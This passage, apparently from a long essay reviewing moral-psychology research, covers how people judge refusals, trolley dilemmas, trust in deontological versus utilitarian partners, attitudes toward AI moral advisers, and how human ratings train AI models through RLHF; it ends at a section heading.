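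The other 32 first decided how many of their own stickers to give the boy, and usually gave three. Among the 30 who gave less than the generous child, 22 still chose him as a friend, but eight chose the stingy one. A dislike of unusual behaviour can't easily explain those eight choices, because five and one are equally far from the usual three. In the second experiment, the two givers were adults, and 28 of the 29 children who gave less than the generous man still chose him. Tasimi and colleagues conclude that children compare themselves mainly with other children. Perhaps adults would likewise feel less shown up by a machine than by a colleague, though this experiment didn't test that.

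The drop from 30 of 32 to 22 of 30 is weak evidence on its own, because it would not have been statistically significant if one of the eight children had chosen differently. But *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* found a similar result on a broader question about norms. It varied how many players cooperated in a two-person game. People punished cooperators more when cooperation was common, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were punishing cooperators for being unusual.

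Suspicion of motives has better support. *Virtue Discounting* reports that people think a good deed shows less virtue when others can see it, and that the reduction roughly doubles when they are told that the person wanted a good reputation. *Too Good to be Liked?* traces some of the dislike of very helpful people to an impression that they have an inflated view of their own kindness (communal narcissism), and some to people comparing themselves with the helper. Suspicion of motives can be reasonable. A donor who calls a photographer before visiting the food bank has given us some evidence about his motives, whereas Tim's readers had learned nothing bad about him when they declined to sign a petition.

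Even so, participants in *Virtue Discounting* still thought well of the people whose motives they doubted. Readers with nothing at stake liked Tim best when he said he was acting for the environment, so stating a moral motive doesn't always make people suspicious.

### Which judge to believe

When researchers randomly assign people to do a task or just watch, and the two groups then disagree about the same refusal, the disagreement must come from something in the judges' situation. The observers aren't necessarily right, since they may know less about the pressures involved, and they give up nothing by admiring someone else's sacrifice.

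Reinhart gives the example of Frank Serpico, a New York police officer who exposed corruption among his colleagues around 1970. Outsiders admired him, but he was later shot, possibly in a set-up by other officers. Colleagues who had taken bribes had a strong reason to think badly of him, so their dislike would have been poor evidence that he had done wrong, even though they knew far more than newspaper readers did about how the police worked. An honest colleague who thought Serpico had accused the wrong people would have been a much better witness.

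The measures also limit what we can conclude about right and wrong. In the detective task, the main score averaged how much participants respected the other person, wanted to work with them and wanted them as a friend. If you have accused a man and expect the refuser to despise you for it, you may sensibly prefer to work with someone else. That preference is closer to a person judgment than an act judgment, and you could have it while accepting that the refuser was right.

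Comfortable people who read about Singer's principle or Farmer's clinics are rarely neutral, because most could have given far more to strangers and chose not to, much like the readers who had turned down the petition before they met Tim. Their dislike of someone who gives nearly everything away may therefore be better evidence about them than about the giver. The same could be true of dislike for the novel's honest critic. A friend who has already told the author "I loved it" has a reason to find the critic cold that a stranger hearing about both of them would lack.

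## From 2009: experiments on how people read moral dilemmas

Even a reader with nothing at stake may judge a different case from the one described. Psychologists have found that readers often doubt the facts they are told to assume in a thought experiment, and that they use a person's moral choices to judge whether they can trust that person. Both findings are relevant to idealized agents, because readers usually have to accept these agents' special qualities without evidence.

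### Doubts about the push

*Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) checked whether people who reject the push in the footbridge case believe that it would save five lives, as the story says. The researchers suspected "unconscious realism", a tendency to replace a story's unlikely assumptions with more realistic ones without noticing. For instance, a reader might feel that one man's body is unlikely to stop a tram.

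Their version of the story tried to prevent such doubts. The man on the bridge wore a heavy backpack, and together they weighed enough to stop the tram. Joe, the bystander, was too light to stop it by jumping himself, and there was no time to take the backpack off. The researchers also asked participants to suspend disbelief, and excluded the 31 of 664 who said they couldn't or wouldn't. The others rated how acceptable Joe's action was, then estimated how likely it was to turn out as described, worse or better in real life.

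Participants who thought a worse result was more likely rated the action as less acceptable, although none had reported trouble suspending disbelief. A second experiment, with 366 people and different tram stories, also found a link between expectations and ratings. Greene and colleagues are cautious about this evidence because participants gave their estimates after their verdicts, so some may have understated the plan's chances to justify those verdicts.

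Measuring expectations also let the researchers adjust for them when comparing versions of the dilemma. Some participants read that Joe pushed the man with his hands, and others that he used a pole. In two more versions, he used a switch, either beside the man or far away, to drop him through a trapdoor. After the adjustment, participants still rated using the pole as worse than using the nearby switch, by 0.4 standard deviations. Using hands instead of a pole made no clear difference, and neither did the distance of the switch. People seemed to object specifically to Joe using his own muscles to move the man.

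Disbelief, at least as measured here, doesn't explain the whole reaction, but the rest isn't obviously moral insight. The man dies for the same purpose whether Joe uses a pole or a switch, and few philosophers would say that the pole makes it worse. In the second experiment, muscular force lowered the ratings only when Joe shoved the man aside on purpose, not when he knocked him off the bridge while running to a switch. Greene and colleagues think this is awkward for philosophers who defend the distinction between intended harm and side effects by its intuitive appeal, because the same intuition also depends on whether the agent's own muscles supplied the force.

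### An answer to a different case

Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues (2018), in *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions*, reported seven studies with 968 participants. Even when participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular outcome, they substituted their own estimates of how likely it was, and these estimates influenced their moral judgments. The journal article on this work, *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* (2018), adds that a feature such as intention may affect judgments partly by changing how likely the outcome seems. If so, two stories meant to differ only in a moral feature may also differ in how believable they are.

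For example, suppose Ann thinks killing someone is acceptable only if it saves, on average, at least two more lives than it takes. If a push is certain to stop the tram, it saves five people and kills one, a net gain of four lives, so she ought to accept it. But she can't help feeling that the push has only a 50% chance of working. The man dies either way, so by her estimate the push saves 2.5 lives on average and takes one. That net gain of 1.5 is below her threshold, so she rejects the push.

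Ann is more confident about the switch, which she gives a 95% chance of working. Diverting the tram would then save 4.75 lives on average and cause 0.95 deaths, a net gain of 3.8 lives, so she accepts it. She applies the same principle to the push, but she doesn't judge that case as written. If *c* is the chance that the push works, its net gain is 5*c* − 1, and she accepts it only when *c* is at least 60%. The researcher records that Ann would divert the tram but wouldn't push the man, and may wrongly conclude that she objects to using a man's body as a tool.

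Ann's answer isn't foolish, and it might well be right on a real bridge. But it is a mistake to treat it as a judgment of someone who *knows* that the push will work. Hare's archangel has this kind of knowledge by stipulation, and a reader who can't believe the stipulation will instead judge an ordinary man who is too confident that the push will stop the tram. Hare explained people's horror at such killings by their upbringing rather than by disbelief.

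Jensen and colleagues' experiments on honesty showed that readers don't ignore every stipulation. Greene and colleagues varied how Joe acted but not how much he knew, so we can't infer from their results how far readers would discount an archangel's knowledge.

### Julie and Mark

Disbelief can also make people look as if they have no reasons for their judgments. In a study from 2000, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues interviewed 31 students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. The researchers wrote the story so that nobody is harmed, and an interviewer reminded the students of this whenever they mentioned harm. By the end, only 32% called the act OK, and many still thought it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding, and it became well-known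 evidence that moral judgments come from feelings, with reasons added later.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story was from 0 to 100. The students found it quite believable that the pair would keep the secret (83), but much less believable that their relationship wouldn't suffer (25) or that they and those close to them would face no bad consequences (20).

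Royzman and colleagues then ran a similar interview with 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved of the act. The interviewer argued that "it's a given that no harm has occurred or will occur". No one who heard this changed their verdict, but the average number of reasons they gave fell from about two to 0.3. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But all 21 then said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences.

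When the interviewers pointed out this inconsistency to 17 of the students, all agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. They had gone along with the stipulation that no harm was possible, but hadn't believed it. Most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if the stipulation were true.

In a third study, 68% of 53 students thought the act was not OK. But only 14 students both believed that it was harmless and held that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had condemned the act, compared with 32 of the other 39. In follow-up interviews, one of the four said he had only meant that society disapproves, and two changed an answer to remove the inconsistency, leaving one student out of 53 who was truly dumbfounded.

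This count is generous to the students because it treats anyone who thinks that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even without harm as having a reason. Haidt could say that such a person is only restating the intuition. Royzman and colleagues also accept that some people may first sense that an act is wrong and then expect it to end badly, in which case removing the doubts might not change the verdict. Still, in the third study, doubts about the siblings' relationship predicted condemnation better than disgust did, which fits the view that the students were judging an act they expected to do damage.

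### Trusting people who reject the push

A reader can accept every fact in a story and still judge the person more than the act. Uhlmann, Zhu and Tannenbaum (2013) reported the lifeboat and hospital experiments, in which participants approved of a decision but thought worse of the man who made it. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) tested whether such suspicion also affects how people use their money.

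They used a trust game, in which an investor decides how much of a small sum to send to a partner. The experimenter multiplies this amount, and the partner decides how much to return. In the version with real money, 144 participants played as investors. Each partner had either approved of pushing the man, because it is better to save five lives than one, or rejected it, because killing people is just wrong. Participants sent 59% of their money when the partner had rejected the push and 40% when the partner had approved of it. They also expected partners who had rejected the push to return more, and 74% would have chosen one of them as a partner.

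The partners had only given an opinion about an imaginary case, but approving of the push reduced what they received by about a third.

Participants weren't just rewarding people who agreed with them. Participants who approved of the push sent similar amounts to partners who approved of it and partners who rejected it. In an earlier version with imaginary money, 35% of those who saw nothing wrong with the push still wanted a partner who had rejected it. In another experiment, participants rated partners who had approved of the push as more moral if those partners said the decision had been very difficult, but didn't send them significantly more money.

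The result depends on the dilemma. In the trapdoor version, participants sent 67% to partners who rejected the sacrifice and 56% to those who approved of it. The switch case produced no consistent difference in trust. In an experiment with 740 people, 70% of those who read the footbridge case wanted a partner who rejected the sacrifice, while 64% of those who read the switch case wanted a partner who approved of it. Everett and colleagues conclude that people distrust those who are willing to use someone as a tool, which diverting a tram doesn't clearly involve. But most participants also approved of diverting it, so a preference for partners who agreed with them may explain some of the reversal.

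Participants don't always trust the person with the stricter rule. In one story, a wounded soldier stuck in a trap begs his commander not to leave him to the enemy, who will torture him to death. Participants sent 64% of their money to partners who thought the commander should kill him, and 51% to partners who said killing is just wrong. Yet they rated the second group as more moral, so an agent can apparently seem morally better and still be a less attractive partner.

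FORRT's replication database entry, *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, lists one attempt to repeat the 2016 findings, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017, and records it as successful. But most of this research used a small set of dilemmas, and *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) found that the advantage doesn't hold in all of them.

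Doubt that the push would work may also contribute to the distrust. Someone like Ann, who gives the push a 50% chance of working, might see a person who approves of it as reckless as well as cold. Everett and colleagues measured morality and trust, but not whether participants thought the push would work, so their results can't separate these two reasons for sending less money.

### Helping strangers before family

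Consequentialism can also require people to help strangers rather than relatives who want their help. Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied this demand in four experiments in *The costs of being consequentialist*. In the first, 192 participants each read one of two stories. In one story, an engineer called Janet must decide whether to spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for flooded families. In the other, a grandmother called Susan has won $2,000, which she could spend on repairing her grandson's car or on mosquito nets for people in poor countries. The average ratings, out of 7, were as follows.

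| | Helped the relative | Helped strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 | 5.93 |
| Trustworthy | 6.02 | 5.60 |
| Loyal | 6.55 | 4.64 |
| Warm | 6.27 | 5.28 |
| Good friend | 6.10 | 5.05 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 | 4.90 |
| Good boss | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 | 5.13 |

Participants thought the woman who helped strangers was just as moral and altruistic as the one who helped her relative, and would make a better president. But they saw her as more calculating and much less loyal, and thought she would be a worse friend and wife. These lower ratings aren't evidence that she did wrong, since participants didn't rate her as less moral. Someone might reasonably want a friend to put friends first without wanting a president to do the same.

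A 2021 experiment led by Everett used dilemmas about the COVID-19 pandemic to test trust in leaders among about 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants trusted leaders less for being willing to sacrifice some people to save more, and trusted them more for giving equal weight to everyone's welfare. Two agents who both aim at the greatest overall good can therefore get opposite reactions, depending on whether people see their willingness to sacrifice or their impartiality.

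In a 2022 paper, Law, Campbell and Gaesser found that people judged helping distant strangers as less morally acceptable when it meant not using the same resources to help someone closer. People also cooperated less with such a helper. Part of this reaction may be a real moral judgment about what we owe those close to us. For example, a person who promised to visit their mother but goes to build houses instead has broken a promise, even if the houses are useful.

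### Why the suspicion can be reasonable

Everett and colleagues call the preference for people who reject such sacrifices "socially rational". They give the example of someone who could steal your laptop, sell it and use the money to save children's lives. A strict consequentialist may think they ought to do this, so you have a reason not to leave your laptop with them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made a similar point in a conversation with Crockett, published by Edge as *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*. He said that you can't fully rely on someone who judges acts by their consequences, because in some circumstances they might break a rule in their dealings with you.

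A second reason for suspicion is that most people find the thought of pushing a man to his death horrible, and someone who approves of it may have overcome that horror or may never have felt it. Everett and colleagues cite studies by Bartels and Pizarro and by Kahane and others, in which people who approved of such sacrifices tended to score higher on antisocial traits and to be less averse to harming others in everyday situations with no greater good at stake. These findings make approving of the push some evidence of callousness.

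Everett and colleagues suggest these preferences may help explain why people have the intuition. Over many generations, people who recoiled from using others would have found partners more easily, so the reaction could have spread. A defender of the push might argue that this debunks the intuition, since the reaction would have spread whether or not pushing is wrong. But if people recoil because they respect others, and others trust them for that reason, the intuition may have spread partly because it responds to something that matters.

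### How accurate the signal is

Few of these experiments checked whether people who reject the sacrifice deserve the extra trust. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (Capraro, Sippel and colleagues, 2018) compared what others expected of these people with how they behaved. One study used a trust game in which investors either sent all their money or kept it. Another asked people to share a small sum with a stranger who could not reward or punish them.

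| | Rejected the sacrifice | Approved of it |
|---|---|---|
| Investors who trusted them | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| Share of the money they returned | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Gift that others expected from them | 30% | 24% |
| Gift they actually made | 22% | 24% |

People expected more from those who rejected the sacrifice than from those who accepted it, but those who rejected it were no more trustworthy or generous. The size of the gap in expectations is uncertain. It is 21 points in the original statistical analysis but 11.5 points based on the percentages in the table, which Capraro, Sippel and colleagues' *Correction* (2019) confirms.

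The data on how the distrusted people behave also come from fairly small groups, 72 in the trust game and 146 in the sharing task, so the studies could have missed a modest difference. Capraro and colleagues started from even odds and put the probability of no difference at over 90% in each study. They add that anonymous games may miss the qualities people want in a friend. Someone who rejects the sacrifice might be no kinder to strangers but more loyal to their own group.

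Capraro and colleagues report that Bostyn and Roets found a mixed pattern in imaginary games. People who rejected such sacrifices were no more trustworthy in a trust game, though others expected them to be. In a group game like Herrmann's, others expected them to cooperate more, and they did.

Approving of a sacrifice may therefore reveal something about a person, but there is only weak evidence that it predicts how well they will treat a partner. An investor who sends a third less money to someone because they approve of the sacrifice is probably overreacting, at least in a game with strangers and small sums.

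### When the agent has a different psychology

A clue that is accurate for people may be useless for other agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 people are callous, and that 60 of them approve of the push, compared with 225 of the other 900. In total, 28.5% approve, close to the 29% in Everett and colleagues' first experiment. About 21% of those who approve are callous, compared with under 6% of those who don't. So it makes sense to be warier of people who approve, although nearly four in five of them aren't callous.

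Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents are again callous, but that all 1,000 reach their verdicts purely by working out the consequences. Being callous doesn't affect the calculation, so 90% of the callous agents and 90% of the others approve of the push. Of the 900 that approve, 90 are callous. That is 10%, the same share as among all 1,000, so approval is not evidence of callousness. Someone who applied the human figure of 21% to these agents would overestimate the risk by a factor of about two.

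The observer in this example knows how many of the agents are callous, but perhaps nobody knows this about an unfamiliar kind of agent. Without the clue, people need other evidence that such an agent is safe. It would be more useful to watch how the agent treats people when harming them would serve no greater good.

Kahneman's reason for suspicion applies even to agents who care about you. An archangel who always does what is best overall would take your laptop if that was best, however much he cared about you. His greater consistency makes this worse for you, because an ordinary consequentialist might be too fond of you to go through with the theft. The same concern could apply to AI advisers, which people also distrust for favouring the greater good.

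This gives the owner a reason to be careful, but it doesn't show that the archangel would be acting wrongly. In the footbridge case, which agent you would prefer also depends on which person you expect to be. Someone who knows they are the man on the bridge has good reason to prefer an agent who won't push. But if you are equally likely to be any of the six people, you have a one-in-six chance of dying if the agent pushes and a five-in-six chance if it doesn't.

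## From 2015: how people judge the moral choices of machines

The partners and helpers in the trust experiments were all human. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) was the first study to compare how people judge a human and a robot facing the same dilemma. Later research suggests that people expect machines to be more utilitarian than humans, but don't necessarily trust machines more for it.

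### Blaming a robot for doing nothing

Malle and colleagues ran two online experiments with 316 participants in total. Participants read a story in which an agent can do nothing and let four people die, or save them by an action that kills one other person. They expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human, and found it more acceptable from a robot. They blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally for either choice. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, by Malle and Scheutz, reports three further studies in which people blamed the robot more for doing nothing than for acting, the reverse of the pattern for the human.

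The difference in how people judge humans and robots depends on how the one person dies. In the 2015 story, the death is a side effect, as in the switch case. Scheutz and Malle also tested a story in which a human or robotic repairman uses one person as a means of saving the four. In that story, people thought the sacrifice was more wrong and more blameworthy than doing nothing, whether the repairman was a human or a robot.

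*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, found in three studies of a military dilemma that people applied the same norms to artificial agents as to humans but blamed them to different degrees, possibly because blame depends on excuses. We can forgive a person who freezes at the thought of killing someone, but a robot presumably feels no horror, so people may see no excuse for letting four people die.

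### Aversion to moral decisions by machines

In 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported that people dislike machines making moral decisions at all, in areas such as transport, parole and healthcare. Describing this work in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) say the aversion seems to come from a belief that machines have no inner experience.

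People still hold that belief. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) asked 587 Americans about 100 AI applications and found that acceptability varied widely and predictably. If people think AI systems in general feel almost nothing, a lack of feeling can't fully explain why they accept some uses and reject others.

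### The same advice from a human and an AI

Myers and Everett studied artificial moral advisers, AI systems designed to help people make ethical decisions. Supporters hope such an adviser would be consistent, impartial and good at predicting outcomes, which would make it a modest version of Hare's archangel.

In the first study, 1,008 people in the UK each read two dilemmas and the advice of two advisers, who were either both human or both AI. In one dilemma, killing someone was the means of saving others, as when a man smothers a crying baby so that enemy soldiers won't find the people hiding in a cellar. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients to a room with one. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it, saying that killing people is just wrong. Participants gave their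 own opinion before rating the adviser.

Participants trusted the AI less than a human who gave identical advice, were less willing to rely on it in future, and would blame someone more for following its advice. These differences were fairly small. Adjusted for participants' own opinions, the standardized estimate of the trust gap was 0.14 when the killing was a means and 0.32 when it was a side effect. Participants still tended to rate the AI's trustworthiness above the middle of the scale.

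Utilitarian advice lowered trust when the killing was a means and raised it when the death was a side effect. Much of this came from people trusting advisers they agreed with, since 70.3% of participants favoured the sacrifice in the side-effect dilemmas and only 42.3% in the others. Once Myers and Everett controlled for agreement, advisers who rejected the sacrifice were trusted slightly more in both types of dilemma (0.09), but agreement had a much larger effect (0.48 to 0.58). The study found no clear difference between humans and AI in how much utilitarian advice affected trust. In an earlier experiment by Young and Monroe with a self-driving car, people trusted humans more than AI and preferred whoever made the sacrifice, but this preference was also similar for humans and AI.

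The second study, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect dilemmas with choices between helping strangers and helping someone close. In one, a father could give his savings to an effective malaria charity or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school. In these dilemmas, 21.9% of participants favoured helping the strangers, while 45% favoured the sacrifice in the dilemmas about killing. Participants again trusted the AI less (0.29), and utilitarian advice now lowered trust in both types of dilemma (0.42).

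After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett found no remaining distrust of advisers who put strangers first. Some distrust of advisers who recommended killing remained. It was stronger for humans than for AI, possibly because participants already expected such advice from an AI. They were more surprised when the AI gave non-utilitarian advice and when the human gave utilitarian advice. Myers and Everett suggest that an AI could usefully raise options that people are reluctant to mention because others would think badly of them.

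People who agreed with a human adviser on one problem tended to expect to agree with that adviser on a different one, but those who agreed with an AI were less inclined to expect further agreement.

### Trust in advisers who never change their answer

Two smaller studies tested whether people distrust AI because they expect it to be erratic. In the second, which had 377 participants, a masked man has planted a bomb at a small company. He will call off the explosion if an employee called James kills a colleague chosen at random. Participants saw what four advisers said about this case and two variations of it:

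| Adviser | James can save 5 | Julie can save 5 | James can save about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Never utilitarian | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Responds to the numbers | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill |
| Erratic | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill |

Participants most trusted the adviser who never recommended killing and least trusted the erratic one. When the researchers revealed that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always recommended killing as the most likely to be an AI. The earlier study, with 189 people, had no such adviser, and its participants thought the erratic one was the most likely to be an AI. People may therefore expect machines to make odd mistakes, but they seem to expect strict utilitarianism even more.

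Participants trusted the adviser who responded to the numbers less than the one who always refused, even though they agreed with both advisers' answers about as much. Similarly, Jensen and colleagues found that people preferred speakers who told the truth without checking whether it would hurt.

As with those speakers, the preference makes sense for bounded agents. But it is a problem for an idealized adviser whose exceptions are always right. People might well trust that adviser less than one that gives worse advice because it never makes exceptions.

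### Inferring good motives from intelligence

*Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine studies with 3,895 participants. They suggest that the most capable machines are often not the ones people suspect most, although the studies of advisers might suggest otherwise. Participants read about an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. In some studies, the agent starts with very low intelligence and becomes superhumanly intelligent through a breakthrough in machine learning or, in Tom's case, a pill.

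The most informative of these studies defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. A more intelligent agent in this sense might well understand moral norms better, but the definition gives no reason to think it cares about them more. Participants inferred both. After the breakthrough, they rated OmegaAI 1.07 standard deviations higher on motivation to help others, avoid harm and be fair, compared with an increase of 0.56 for Tom. Their trust in OmegaAI rose by 1.05 standard deviations, while their trust in Tom hardly changed.

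It isn't clear that people draw this inference more strongly about machines. Participants trusted Tom much more than OmegaAI to begin with, so trust in OmegaAI had more room to rise. In another study, 365 people who were asked directly how much the breakthrough had changed the agent expected the same increase in moral motivation for Tom and OmegaAI. They also expected OmegaAI to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so the inference doesn't always make people feel safe.

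Myers and Everett contrast these beliefs with the orthogonality thesis, a claim from AI safety research that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. They accept that more capable AI models currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but attribute this largely to developers' deliberate safety training. People who infer good values from intelligence may thus be right about the models they know but wrong about an equally capable model that nobody trained to be safe. The answers may also be out of date. The data record, *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025*, states that the researchers collected them in 2023, when most people had much less experience with chatbots.

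These findings are compatible with the distrust of artificial advisers, because people can trust an AI less than a human and still trust a clever AI more than a stupid one. In one of the 2026 studies, participants trusted a highly intelligent AI about as much as an equally intelligent human. Intuitions about idealized agents can therefore also be too generous, when people treat one ideal quality as evidence of another.

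### Following advice from an AI people trust less

Trust ratings don't measure whether people will follow the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday dilemmas. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. An adviser recommends either keeping the promise or taking the higher price.

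In the first study, 189 participants read advice written by GPT-4o. Half believed GPT-4o had written it, and half believed a man with a PhD in philosophy had. They rated the philosopher more reliable (57.6 against 51.1 out of 100), and more trustworthy when the advice was unselfish. But the advice was equally persuasive from either source. People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read unselfish advice.

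The second study let 490 people question a real AI model before it advised them. The researchers had instructed the model to give some of them useless advice. One participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, and the model recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants thought this version was terrible, but its later advice about the dilemma changed their minds about as much as the good version's did.

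A third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selfish advice. Advice with a neutral summary of the dilemma in place of reasons worked as well as advice with sensible reasons. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated, pushed people about 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, defer to it without really weighing the reasons.

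Deferring like this may be reasonable when the stakes are low, but it makes ordinary caution protect people less. If a model's bad moral advice sounds sensible, people may follow it even while telling researchers that they don't trust the model much.

### When the rule is already settled

All these advisers had to decide what was right. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, gave AI a different job, which was to check that a company follows ethical rules others have already made. In the first three of their five studies, participants read that either an AI system or one of the company's executives did the checking. Most then rated how likely they were to buy from the company. The bank's rating also included how appropriate participants found the checker's actions. The averages, out of 7, were as follows:

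| Company | Participants | AI checks | Executive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletic shoes | 259 | 4.88 | 4.53 |
| Milk | 203 | 5.14 | 4.64 |
| T-shirts | 193 | 4.86 | 4.48 |
| Bank | 299 | 5.24 | 4.21 |

The AI also did better on questions about appropriateness, which the researchers adapted from Bigman and Gray's work. So the aversion reported in 2018 can reverse when the machine only enforces a rule.

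Participants thought the AI was less likely to have an ulterior motive. This is plausible, but the comparison favored the AI because the executives in the stories had a stated financial interest in breaking the rules. A human inspector from outside the company might have done as well as the AI.

A fourth study, with 601 people, tried to test the explanation by telling some participants that the AI or executive had previously put profit before ethics. If motives explain the preference for AI, this information should have removed it, but the preference barely changed. The test was inconclusive, though, because participants still suspected the executive of worse motives than the AI.

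In the last study, which didn't use the word "executive", 302 people rated whether an AI or a human called Everett would produce more ethical results. On a scale where 100 is the strongest preference for the AI, the average was 46.9 when the job was to enforce existing rules and 34.5 when it was to decide what the rules should be. The first figure is not statistically different from an even split. People are more willing to have an AI enforce moral rules than make them, but this study doesn't show that they prefer an AI enforcer to a human who has no obvious conflict of interest.

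### Which standard people apply

People seem to apply much the same moral rules to machines as to humans. They object to using someone as a means whether a human or a robot does it, and in the advice studies they trusted both human and AI advisers less for recommending it, though they were somewhat stricter with AI. The clearest sign of a different standard is that people blame a machine more than a human for letting four people die when it could have saved them by sacrificing one. Even so, they may be applying the same rule and accepting fewer excuses from the machine.

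The task can matter more than whether the agent is a machine. People judge an AI most favorably when the rule is settled and a human in its place could gain by breaking it, and less favorably when the AI has to decide what the rule should be. Presentation also matters. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which trust depended on how well an AI's communication style suited the seriousness of the situation.

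People's belief that machines lack an inner life may explain some of these differences. Someone who has to decide whether a patient should die ought to care about the patient, so a lack of feeling counts against a machine. A factory inspector mainly needs to resist bribes, and a machine without desires is hard to bribe. Both reactions are reasonable if the belief is correct and the machine works as intended. But an AI with no money to gain can still favour its developer's products, and people who look only for human motives could miss this bias.

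None of these experiments tested an AI that refuses to tell white lies. They do suggest that people might forgive an AI more easily than a human for criticizing a friend's novel, because they wouldn't suspect the AI of envy or showing off. But someone who thinks a kind lie is sometimes right would still object to the AI's honesty, even if they were sure it had no bad motive.

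## From 2017: human ratings as the signal that trains AI

AI developers have people, known as raters, score or compare their models' answers, and then train the models to give answers that raters like. Raters' judgments therefore change how a model behaves, whereas a reader who thinks less of the novel's honest critic does the critic no harm. If raters apply intuitions they learned among ordinary people, a model could learn to avoid conduct that is right but unfamiliar.

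### From paired answers to a trained model

This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An influential early version appeared in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Some goals, such as a backflip, were easy to recognize but hard to define in code, so contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better one. About an hour of this was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

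With a chatbot, the process has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request.
2. A rater reads both and picks the better one.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They adjust it until its scores predict the raters' choices.
4. The chatbot answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

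Nobody has to read the answers in the last step, so a limited number of human choices can influence a huge number of answers.

The reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answer A has the score *r*A and answer B has the score *r*B, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

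Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The formula assumes that a rater will sometimes pick the worse answer, especially when the two are close. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. But neither assumption accounts for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, says that it lacks information about raters' systematic biases and that this could lead to poor inferences about what they prefer.

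### How much human rating remains in 2026

Human ratings are now one training signal among several. In mathematics and programming, developers can often check an answer automatically, for example by running the code. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes this approach and AI feedback, in which another AI model, rather than a person, rates the answers. That model may follow a written constitution or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for scoring an answer. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), recent technical reports suggest that rubrics are now useful in large-scale training.

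Still, *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the dominant paradigm. Anthropic says in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection". It also says that training aimed to align the model with the company's constitution, but not how much the workers' preferences and the constitution each contributed. Companies disclose little about this part of training, so outsiders can't tell how much of a model's moral behaviour comes from raters.

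Human ratings probably make up a larger share of the training signal for questions like the one about the novel than for mathematics, because no program can check whether a review was candid or kind enough. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes human preferences and rubrics as the two main training signals where automatic checks aren't available.

Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily remove human intuitions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that AI feedback is meant to approximate human judgments at a lower cost and inherits many of the same problems. People also have to choose the principles an AI judge applies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people may endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and may react differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users".

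### An invented example with 101 raters

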